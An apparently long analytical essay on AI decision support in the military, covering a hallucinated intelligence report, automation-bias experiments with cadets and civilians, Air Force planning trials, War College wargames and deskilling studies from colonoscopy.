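If the boarding had gone ahead, the boarding party would presumably have opened the cargo and found the mistake, whatever the diplomatic or military consequences. Many intelligence errors are never tested this way. A false report that only moves a patrol or adds a name to a watch list may stay in the files as fact. One of CNN's sources said that the ship was not an isolated case, but without a count of the others, we can infer very little from this one about what share of errors officials catch.

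### No common standard for checking

US officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI tools, under inconsistent instructions and safety standards. No single set of rules defines how staff must verify AI-generated information before they act on it. This matters most for documents that circulate. If one command makes its analysts trace every claim to a source and another does not, their reports may still have the same format, so a reader elsewhere cannot tell how much each has been checked.

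Schuler notes that the Pentagon's general principles require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, and make personnel responsible for exercising appropriate judgement. But a tool that logs every query could count as traceable even if the reports produced with it carry no sign that AI was involved. To prevent this, the traceability principle would have to cover the reports as well, perhaps through a provenance label.

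It is less clear that a common standard would have stopped this analyst. Checking a grave claim against its source is an old practice, and someone who skips it under the old rules may skip it under new ones. Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI adds to the pressure on analysts to produce and distribute intelligence quickly. The Pentagon's AI strategy is meanwhile extending the tools to some three million people. The officials also thought that younger analysts, who are used to such tools, may trust them too readily, but they offered no figures, and older professionals often make similar complaints about younger ones. Their claim about pressure is more plausible, because a supervisor may well stop allowing a day for a report that a chatbot can produce in minutes.

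Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, asking them to give inspectors general unrestricted access to information about the ship incident and the Minab strike. Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026) covered the letter on 20 September. The letter does not independently confirm the press accounts, because the senators cite public reports and write of a "potential" hallucination (Gulf News, *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*). The senators also write that Special Operations Command Pacific distributed the false intelligence, while the press accounts say only that the underlying information about the manifest came from that command.

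The senators want standards strong enough that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard can prevent every AI error, just as none can prevent every human error, and a command that took the demand literally would have to stop using AI or stop distributing reports. More practically, the senators asked the inspectors general to look for other serious failures in AI-enabled targeting that nobody has disclosed, which would begin to show how many there have been. An inspector with full access could also read the analyst's exchange with the chatbot, check how the report described its sources, and find out who asked for the closer reading and why. If a checklist required that reading, other headquarters could use the same checklist before aircraft take off.

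## Experiments with cadets and military staffs

Accident investigators study cases in which officers relied on wrong information. They rarely learn how often the same officers caught a mistake or rejected correct advice from a machine. An experimenter can count all of these because she decides in advance which advice will be wrong. But experiments are less realistic, since most participants sit alone at a screen and no lives depend on their answers.

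### Aircraft identification at West Point

Kahn and colleagues ran their experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians who had taken the same test in a larger survey in 2022. To match the cadets, they included only civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the full survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia.

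Participants had to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wingtips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In the five easier rounds, they could see enough to work out the answer by comparing the picture with a guide. In some of the harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden.

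In eight of the nine conditions, a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, offered a recommendation after the participant's first answer. Participants also learned whether this adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still being tested. They could then keep their answer or change it. In the ninth condition, participants learned that their team could not reach them, so they received no advice and could not change their answer.

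Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians, in 3.9% of trials compared with 9.0%. When the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. But the two groups failed to follow correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians.

Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed 8.5% of their answers when it had been tested extensively and 4.6% when testing was incomplete, while civilians changed 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made no significant difference to the cadets. The absolute rates are uncertain because the paper's descriptive tables show cadets changing 14% of their answers and civilians 23%, about twice the averages in its text. Civilians changed their answers far more often than cadets in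 both the tables and the text.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the response to testing as a sign of calibrated trust. That response is sensible if the description is all one has to go on. In this experiment, though, the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so an adviser described as tested was wrong about as often as one described as untested. The cadets listened to claims about testing, which helps a headquarters only if the claims are true. Some staff at Central Command believed that Maven would flag old data, and they would presumably have done well on this part of the experiment.

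### What the percentages measure

The two sets of rates for following wrong advice use different denominators. Everyone had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, which should give about 524 trials for the cadets (236 × 5 × 4/9) and 1,560 for the civilians. The table in the paper reports 516 and 1,592, so it almost certainly includes every easy trial with AI advice, right or wrong. If half the advice was wrong, counting only the trials with wrong advice doubles the rates.

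| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of wrong-advice trials, if half the advice was wrong | 8% | 18% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 | 718 |
| Share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Share of correct-advice trials, if half the advice was right | 89% | 90% |

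About one cadet in twelve (8%) followed the machine's advice when it was wrong. This figure and the 18% are very close to the adjusted rates, which come from a regression on wrong-advice trials alone. They are the better figures to quote, because a commander wants to know what happens when the machine is wrong.

The figures for rejecting correct advice have a more serious problem, because Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. A cadet who correctly calls an aircraft hostile, hears the AI agree and keeps her answer is therefore counted as rejecting correct advice. The paper mentions a filter for advice that contradicted the first answer, but the aversion counts are too large for the filter to have been applied to them. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right. If they did about as well in the easy rounds, they started with a wrong answer in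 only about 59 of the 258 trials with correct advice. Even if they had guessed, they would have started wrong in only about 129. Both numbers are well below the 229 rejections counted, so many, and probably most, of those rejections came from people who were already right.

This undermines the paper's conclusions that people discount correct advice much more often than they accept wrong advice, and that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not reduce algorithm aversion. A rough recalculation suggests that cadets were also better than civilians at accepting correct advice. Of perhaps 59 cadet answers that started wrong, about 29 changed to match correct advice, so cadets refused good advice about half the time. Civilians got only 52% of the practice rounds right, so perhaps 382 of their answers started wrong. About 78 of those changed, so civilians refused good advice about 80%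 of the time.

These estimates could be far off. A practice score of 52% is barely better than guessing, and civilians may have improved once they understood the task. If they got 70% of the easy rounds right, their refusal rate would fall to about two-thirds. Kahn and colleagues could resolve this by publishing how many first answers were wrong in the trials with correct advice. They concede that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

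### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians, though they say they cannot prove it. All West Point cadets study warfighting and the basics of AI. The cadets scored higher than the civilians on every measure of AI knowledge and experience, and their opinions were more cautious. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by about seven percentage points, while the civilians agreed by 27 points. But the cadets were also more positive about AI's benefits, so their caution doesn't look like general hostility to the technology.

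The regression gives the education argument little support. Participants' AI background did not significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and civilians remained after the researchers adjusted for it. The cadets may have taken the aircraft identification task more seriously because it resembles their future work. Differences between countries may also have contributed, since the cadets all attended one American academy, the civilians came from nine countries, and the regression doesn't adjust for country.

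In the larger survey's full sample of 9,000, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to algorithms. Automation bias appeared among people with some knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate what they know. A linear regression could easily miss such a curve, which is one reason why a simple measure of AI knowledge might fail to predict errors.

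If the curve also describes how one person changes while learning, a short introduction to AI might turn an officer who distrusts it into one who trusts it too much. The survey can't show this, because it compared different people at one time and didn't teach them anything. It also included very few experts, with only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answering both of its AI knowledge questions correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

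The three-year gap between the samples is another problem. Kahn and colleagues argue that it matters little, because identifying an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology and most people still know little about AI. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and a student in 2025 had probably used a chatbot that made things up. Civilians tested in 2025 might also have been warier of AI advice. The researchers could check this by giving the test, which took cadets a median of 12 minutes, to a new group of students at a civilian American university.

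### How far the result carries over to a headquarters

A 22-year-old cadet may not respond to AI advice as a commander would. The 236 participants volunteered after the course director emailed 529 cadets, and they received a tiny amount of course credit. Each worked alone for a few minutes and was presumably rested. The Patriot crews in 2003 and the targeteers before Minab worked in teams for hours or days, under superiors who wanted results. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing older officers, sergeants and members of other services, and studying teams in the laboratory.

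The accuracy of the advice also limits what one can infer, because an adviser that is right half the time on a question with two answers is no better than a coin toss. The best policy in the easy rounds was to check the picture again and ignore the advice, so a person who hates changing her mind would have scored well. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same stubbornness would make her reject a lot of good advice. People also seem to be less vigilant with reliable machines. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets' 8% might therefore be higher with a system that had been right fifty times in a row.

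The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants always answered before receiving advice, and those who got no advice could not revise their answers. Some staff may have made errors of this kind before the strike on Minab. The main results also cover only wrong advice from the AI. It is quite plausible that cadets would follow a mistaken human analyst just as often, because they switched answers at similar rates for both kinds of adviser. If so, the finding would be about advice in general, and the remedy would have little to do with machines.

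### Israeli personnel and simulated strikes

A much larger study found that military personnel were warier of AI than of people. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and asked participants to make decisions about strikes.

Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, summarises a study he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision support system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants got more detailed information. The team found no automation bias. The University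 of Haifa's description of the project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, had left open whether people would defer to AI because it seemed objective.

These results seem to conflict with the accounts of Lavender, in which officers approved names in seconds, but both could be accurate. An officer with a long list and a superior demanding targets may approve AI recommendations that he would have questioned under less pressure. The experiment measured how people react to the source of a recommendation, whereas much of the pressure in Gaza came from the number of recommendations and the orders about how to treat them.

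"Aversion" may also be the wrong word for what the Israeli participants did. Someone who does not know how accurate a system is, and who will kill many bystanders if it is wrong, has good reason to ask for more evidence. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. The reduced aversion is an improvement if the features persuaded people to approve sound strikes, but approvals would also rise if the features made weak recommendations look convincing. To tell these apart, researchers would have to include clearly wrong strikes and count how many people approved them with and without the explanation.

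Shereshevsky acknowledges the limits of a single study. More broadly, he criticises legal scholars for often assuming, without evidence or any mention of the research on aversion, that officers will approve whatever a machine recommends. The criticism is fair, and the experiment supports it, since the cadets ignored wrong advice more than nine times in ten.

The Australian Army Research Centre published an experiment that recorded participants' decisions about using lethal force in realistic simulations, instead of surveying them about what they would do. Its findings suggest that people working with a decision support system may not always give weight to its data. A commander could easily mistake ignoring the system for scepticism, but scepticism involves judging the advice, and a person who never considers it will miss good advice.

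### What senior officers say they trust

Cadets will not command brigades for many years, but *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw their generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that US Army forces use in a large war against an equally strong enemy. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians killed and who regulated it. Officers then rated their trust in the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1. This design, a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature matters while the others vary.

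| Feature of the AI technology | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Control shared with a human | 0.68 |
| US regulation | 0.66 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Civilian deaths had the largest effect on officers' trust in AI, which was 0.31 lower at the highest number of deaths than at the lowest. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when it contributed a lot to the mission. Whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space made no clear difference, nor did whether China or France had also adopted it.

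Some officers explained their ratings. One wanted accuracy above 95% from a strike system that had no human to hold accountable. Another wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but accepted that it would be a big part of the future. If he meant this literally, he will sooner or later reject advice that is better than his own judgement, but he may only have meant that he would keep checking.

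Trust rose with precision, as it should if trust is calibrated. But international regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation, nearly as much as the 0.11 gained by going from moderate to maximum precision, even though regulation does not by itself make software more accurate. Officers may reasonably have taken regulation as a sign that somebody had tested the system, or they may have valued the legal protection if something went wrong. Lushenko mentions the second possibility when he suggests that broad oversight could spread accountability for civilian casualties.

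*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier summary, reported that service members question the merits of working with AI in such a war. The figures are slightly more positive, with most averages between 0.58 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral. This looks like mild trust with conditions.

The survey is weak evidence of how these officers would treat AI advice. Lushenko presents it as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenario concerned technology in the field, and nobody in it was weighing a recommendation. Officers also said whether they trusted the AI after learning how many people it had killed, whereas a commander has to decide before knowing the outcome. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. It also recorded only what officers said, so it does not show whether the man who will never fully trust AI would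 catch its next mistake.

### Machine-made plans in the DASH trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which software companies and military personnel worked on the same planning problems. The trials show how good AI advice can be, whereas the West Point experiment artificially set the advice to be right half the time.

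The second trial took place in Las Vegas in the summer. Software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. The US Department of War reported that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, after two weeks of development. The software was about as accurate as humans. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

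The software produced far more solutions than anyone could check. Reviewing 6,000 at one minute each would take 100 hours. If 70% were valid, 1,800 would be invalid, and the improved algorithm would still leave up to 600 invalid ones. In practice, a staff would look at the top few for each problem, so the software's ranking matters more than the quality of the whole set.

The mistakes were also hard to spot. In Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*, an official said that the software might, for example, choose the wrong sensor for the weather, but did not propose anything absurd, like sending tanks on air missions. He expected humans to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with an enthusiastic press release from a few days earlier, in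 which a colonel said human-machine teaming was "no longer theoretical".

In the third trial, held in September 2025, six companies' tools competed with American, Canadian and British personnel on problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a Navy vessel drifting without power. According to Nellis Air Force Base, people took around 19 minutes to draft courses of action, and 48% of these were viable and tactically valid. The software took under a minute, and the best tool scored 97%.

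Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most knew air operations but also had to plan for land, sea, space and cyberspace, and one was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, and the humans forgot much of it under pressure. The company that made the best tool had reformatted all the data and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. None of the six tools was ready for operational use, and drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan.

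The headline comparison is also between the best of six tools and the typical human. Some of the best tool's lead may have been luck, and an armed force cannot know before a war which of its tools will perform best. The average tool's score and the best human team's score would make the comparison fairer. Even so, the human figure should worry anyone who considers staff work a reliable check on software, since real staffs also face unfamiliar problems under stress.

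None of these experiments measured whether people could identify the bad plans, which is harder when the tool is very accurate. Suppose an officer can tell a viable plan from a bad one 80% of the time. If she reviews 1,000 plans from a tool whose plans are viable 97% of the time, she will reject 24 of the 30 bad plans and 194 good ones, so nearly nine out of ten of her rejections will be mistakes. If the tool's plans are viable only 70% of the time, she will reject 240 bad plans and 140 good ones, so most of her rejections will be right. When she doubts a plan from the more accurate tool, she would do better to check a specific point, such as the sensor and the weather forecast, before rejecting it.

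### Wargames with AI on the staff

Staff wargames more closely resemble how a headquarters uses advice, because people argue about it and build on it. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two games that the US Army War College held in July 2025. Participants used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

In a game about the Pacific on 18 July, the organisers discouraged one team from using Donovan at the start. The team asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed it. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team noticed the flaw half an hour into play, but one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

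They call this anchoring, meaning that a first suggestion limits later thinking. The remark is a vivid example of automation bias, because the player was defending the plan against evidence the team had already found. But staffs also become attached to their own first plans, and one team's behaviour is not enough to tell whether it would have dropped a colleague's bad idea any sooner. The rest of the team did find the mistake, apparently without help.

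In the other game, on 1 July, Army strategists in training proposed US responses to a Chinese cyberattack. None of their proposals dealt with Taiwan, and Donovan did not prompt them to consider it. The facilitator noticed the same gap he had seen in student papers since Taiwan became less prominent in the news.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent, and that prompting cannot fix this. One omission is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Taiwan is among the most discussed subjects in American strategy, so a model probably would not need an unprecedented insight to bring it up. Asking Donovan what the proposals had overlooked would have been a good test. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so its failures are a poor guide to later models. The game is better evidence about people, since the students also left Taiwan out and needed an experienced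 human to tell them.

The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than the one Donovan had first recommended, but they shared the system's blind spot. In the other game, a player stuck with the AI's plan even after its flaw was known. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence anecdotal. They recommend that staffs think about a problem before consulting the AI, and that trainers let officers see the models fail.

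A wargame could test this properly with little extra effort. The organisers could give 20 teams the same plan with a hidden fuel shortage, tell half that an AI drafted it and half that a staff officer did, and time how long each team took to find the shortage. In another round, they could remove a threat from the map and see whether teams with an AI system missed it more often than teams without one, which would measure the errors of omission that the West Point experiment could not. The War College is already expanding its use of AI in theatre-level games, so it may soon have enough teams.

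## Loss of judgement through reliance, and officer education

The West Point cadets worked with machine advice for about 12 minutes, but an officer who joins the army today may work with it for 20 years before commanding a brigade. Several writers fear that those years will leave her less able to judge the advice through deskilling, the loss of a skill that people stop practising because a machine does the work.

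### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises:

1. Commanders acquire judgement by making decisions and seeing what follows.
2. Decision support systems take over much of this practice.
3. Without practice, experienced officers lose the skill and new ones never acquire it.
4. Commanders keep the authority to overrule the system.

If all four are true, later commanders will be able to overrule a system but won't know when they should.

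The first premise, that judgement develops through practice, is older than computers. The Prussian military theorist Clausewitz called a commander's ability to grasp quickly what matters in a confusing situation *coup d'œil*. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) accept that this intuition is partly inborn, but hold that officers develop it through education, experience and repeated decisions under uncertainty. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They draw on Aristotle, who thought that people become brave by doing brave things, and are concerned with practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters morally in a particular situation and act on it.

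Ringquist and Thompson write that habits form whether or not anyone intends them to, so an officer who accepts the AI's answer every day is practising deference. They call the result "moral deskilling" and think it can happen even while AI makes decisions more accurate. They also consider it imprudent for an officer to routinely ignore useful tools.

Moral deskilling would be hard to detect, because an officer who has stopped asking whether a river crossing is worth the casualties could still produce competent plans for years. The loss of a technical skill is easier to notice, since a planner who has forgotten how to estimate the time needed to cross will soon produce a bad timetable.

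Officers also learn little from practice if the results they see are misleading. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) warn that the data systems that inform a decision may also be the source for reports of its effects, so staff infer what happened instead of observing it. An officer could then make a hundred decisions and learn mostly the assumptions already built into the system. Annett and Giordano also claim that people question a system less as it performs well, until they give its reasoning as much weight as their own analysis, or more. They call these effects "measurable" but give no measurements.

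The third premise does not fully support the conclusion, because making a plan and finding the flaw in somebody else's are different skills. Field Marshal Slim wrote almost none of the orders issued in his name, yet presumably he could still recognise a bad one. But he had learned his trade before he had a staff to write for him, and an officer who uses planning software from the start of their career may not have learned the trade first.

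### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The two Wharton School researchers ran three experiments with 1,372 people in all. Each person got seven puzzles from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong and a little thought gives the right one. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

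Participants could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o) next to each puzzle but did not have to accept what it said. Hidden instructions made it give a short explanation with either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot, which they did on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

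| First experiment | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People with the chatbot were also more confident, by 11.7 points on a 100-point scale, although about half of its answers were wrong.

The 79.8% figure overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the intuitive one and many people who followed it would have made the same mistake alone. Correct answers fell from 45.8% to 31.5%, and this drop of 14.3 points is a better measure. People consulted the faulty chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles. If it had no effect on the other puzzles, it turned a right answer into a wrong one on about 27% of the puzzles where they used it (14.3 ÷ 52.8), which is still a large effect for a tool they could ignore.

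In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time, which was not reliably different from the 74.6% for people without a time limit. But they answered fewer puzzles correctly (38.9% compared with 51.9%), partly because Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer.

When Shaw and Nave pooled all the experiments, they found that time pressure increased surrender relative to correct overrides. The share of cases in which people rejected a wrong answer and found the right one fell by about 12 points, to 6.2%. About eight of those points shifted to cases in which people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave a wrong one of their own. The deadline seems to have harmed their ability to solve the puzzle more than their willingness to doubt the machine. A hurried commander may likewise sense that a recommendation is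 wrong but have no time to work out a better one.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so it is unclear which helped. Knowing this would be useful for officer training, because an instructor can provide feedback much more easily than a cash prize.

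### Why the cadets and the puzzle-solvers differ

About 8% of the West Point cadets followed wrong machine advice, compared with 79.8% among Shaw and Nave's participants. Part of the gap arises because the cadets' figure includes everyone who received wrong advice, whereas the 79.8% covers only people who chose to ask the chatbot. Across all the puzzles with a faulty chatbot, Shaw and Nave's participants asked for and followed its wrong answer about 42% of the time.

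The timing of advice may also matter. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, while the puzzle-solvers could ask the chatbot before thinking about the problem. The comparison proves little because the tasks and the people were so different, but it gives some support to making staffs plan before they consult a machine.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people in high-stakes operations accepted 60% to 80% of automated recommendations, even demonstrably wrong ones. The rate varies widely with the set-up, so a commander should not assume that a range like this applies to her own staff.

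Wharton Executive Education (2026) says the puzzle experiments matter to anyone who manages people. The experiments are good evidence that people will accept a fluent wrong answer to a question they could have solved, but each person took part in only one session, so the results are not evidence of deskilling. Shaw and Nave themselves call for studies of repeated use.

### Endoscopists who got used to AI

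The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting adenomas in late 2021. The software ran only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

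The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Poland also suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that doctors may have found less because they were busier or more tired. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months.

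A further reason for doubt is that, with the AI switched on, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% that doctors had achieved unaided a few months earlier. This gap is small enough to be chance, but it fits with a change in workload or patients that lowered detection whether or not the AI was used. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per examination barely changed.

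*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), offers evidence against deskilling. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

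| Norwegian doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval for the odds ratio was 0.76 to 1.12, where 1 means no change. The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls below that range, so a lasting loss that large looks unlikely in Norway. However, the two teams counted different things, and the experienced Norwegians may have had little to lose because the AI had never helped them.

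Pedersen and colleagues suggest how the results could be reconciled. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Polish doctors' loss may have been temporary, and they may have been paying less attention because they were used to having help.

If headquarters officers have only become less attentive through relying on the software, a few days of work without it might restore their attention, but if they have lost the skill itself, they need retraining. Even a temporary lapse could be dangerous, because the staff would not have a few days to recover if an enemy jammed the network.

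### From clinics to headquarters

In some ways, a staff could lose skill faster than the Polish doctors. The doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, but a staff that used planning software in every exercise would get no unaided practice. Doctors also examine patients all year, whereas a brigade staff may plan a major operation only a few times a year. But a doctor relies on her own eyes to find growths, while officers argue over a plan together, so a few officers who have kept the skill may be enough to correct the rest.

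None of these studies measured deskilling in a military staff. Ringquist and Thompson use the war in Gaza to illustrate how AI speeds up targeting, but decline to say whether any Israeli officer lost judgement as a result. Like Annett and Giordano, they base their case on reasoning about habit.

A test would be fairly easy to design. An army could take 20 staffs of similar ability and have ten use AI in every exercise for a year and the other ten use none. All 20 would then plan the same operation with the network down, and umpires who did not know which staff was which would score the plans. Finally, all 20 would review a set of machine-made plans, some of them flawed. The second task matters more because only it tests the argument's conclusion. Even the endoscopy studies measured how well doctors worked alone, not whether they could still tell when the AI was wrong.

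### Time saved and older routines

One objection to the second premise, that AI takes over the practice, is that much staff work has never exercised anyone's judgement. An officer who spends the night copying grid references into an order learns nothing about the enemy, and if software does the copying, she can use the time to think or sleep. Older routines could also discourage thought. A staff can fill in a matrix of courses of action as mechanically as it can accept a machine's ranking, and the Center for Army Lessons Learned found units skipping whole planning steps well before chatbots came into use.

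The time software saves could even give officers more practice. Suppose a staff has 60 training days a year, and a planning exercise takes six days by hand or two with software. It could do ten exercises by hand, 30 with software, or five by hand and 15 with software. Compared with working only by hand, the mixed programme halves the unaided practice but doubles the number of operations the staff thinks through, and it lets officers see the software make mistakes.

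An army may not use the saved time this way, though. Before the strike on Minab, the people in charge used it to prepare more targets. Annett and Giordano point out that continuously checking a new tool also takes up some of the saved time, and that the pressure for speed tempts people to skip the checks.

It can also be hard to tell which tasks are drudgery and which give officers practice in judgement. Writing up an intelligence report, which the analyst in the Chinese ship case gave to a chatbot, looks like a chore but exercises judgement. An army that wants to protect judgement therefore has to work out, task by task, where its officers use it, because a general rule of giving AI the routine work doesn't identify those tasks.

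Ringquist and Thompson argue that staffs will sometimes have to work without AI, and that adversaries can probe its limits. They are answering the more radical argument that, if the system is better than the officer and always available, losing the skill does no more harm than forgetting how to use a slide rule. Their two points seem right, and they suggest which skills to protect first: planning adequately when the network fails, and noticing when a situation no longer resembles those in which the system did well.

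### Training officers to question AI

Telling officers to be more sceptical is not enough, because those who cannot tell good advice from bad will simply reject more of both.

The most common proposal is to teach officers technical literacy. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article from the Australian Army Research Centre, argues that officers should be able to question a system's assumptions and spot likely errors. It treats the claim by Shyam Sankar, a Palantir executive, that "warfighters need to know how to code" as an exaggeration, which seems right. Some staff at Central Command thought Maven would flag old data, and one accurate sentence about what Maven checked would have helped them more than a programming course. General knowledge of AI did not predict which West Point participants followed wrong advice, so armies should probably teach the limits of the particular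 systems that officers will use.

Ringquist and Thompson propose that students learn staff processes both with and without AI. They compare AI to a multiplier, which makes a capable soldier more capable and a poor one worse. The Norwegian trial does not fit this comparison, since the less experienced doctors gained most from the software. The proposal is still sensible, because students who have planned an operation themselves can compare their plan with the AI's. But they may become attached to their own plan. By a rough estimate, the cadets, who also had to give their own answer first, rejected about half of the advice that would have corrected them.

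The Australian article also recommends exercises in which the software makes plausible but flawed recommendations. Shaw and Nave's third experiment gives this idea some support, provided that students learn promptly which recommendations were wrong. Deciding how many errors to plant is difficult. If the real system is wrong 5% of the time and the exercise copies that rate, a student must see 59 recommendations to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one error. If half the recommendations are wrong, she gets plenty of practice but learns to distrust a system that is usually right. An instructor could run a short drill with many errors, then a longer exercise at the realistic rate, and tell students that the error rates differ. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, such as an enemy battery missing from the map.

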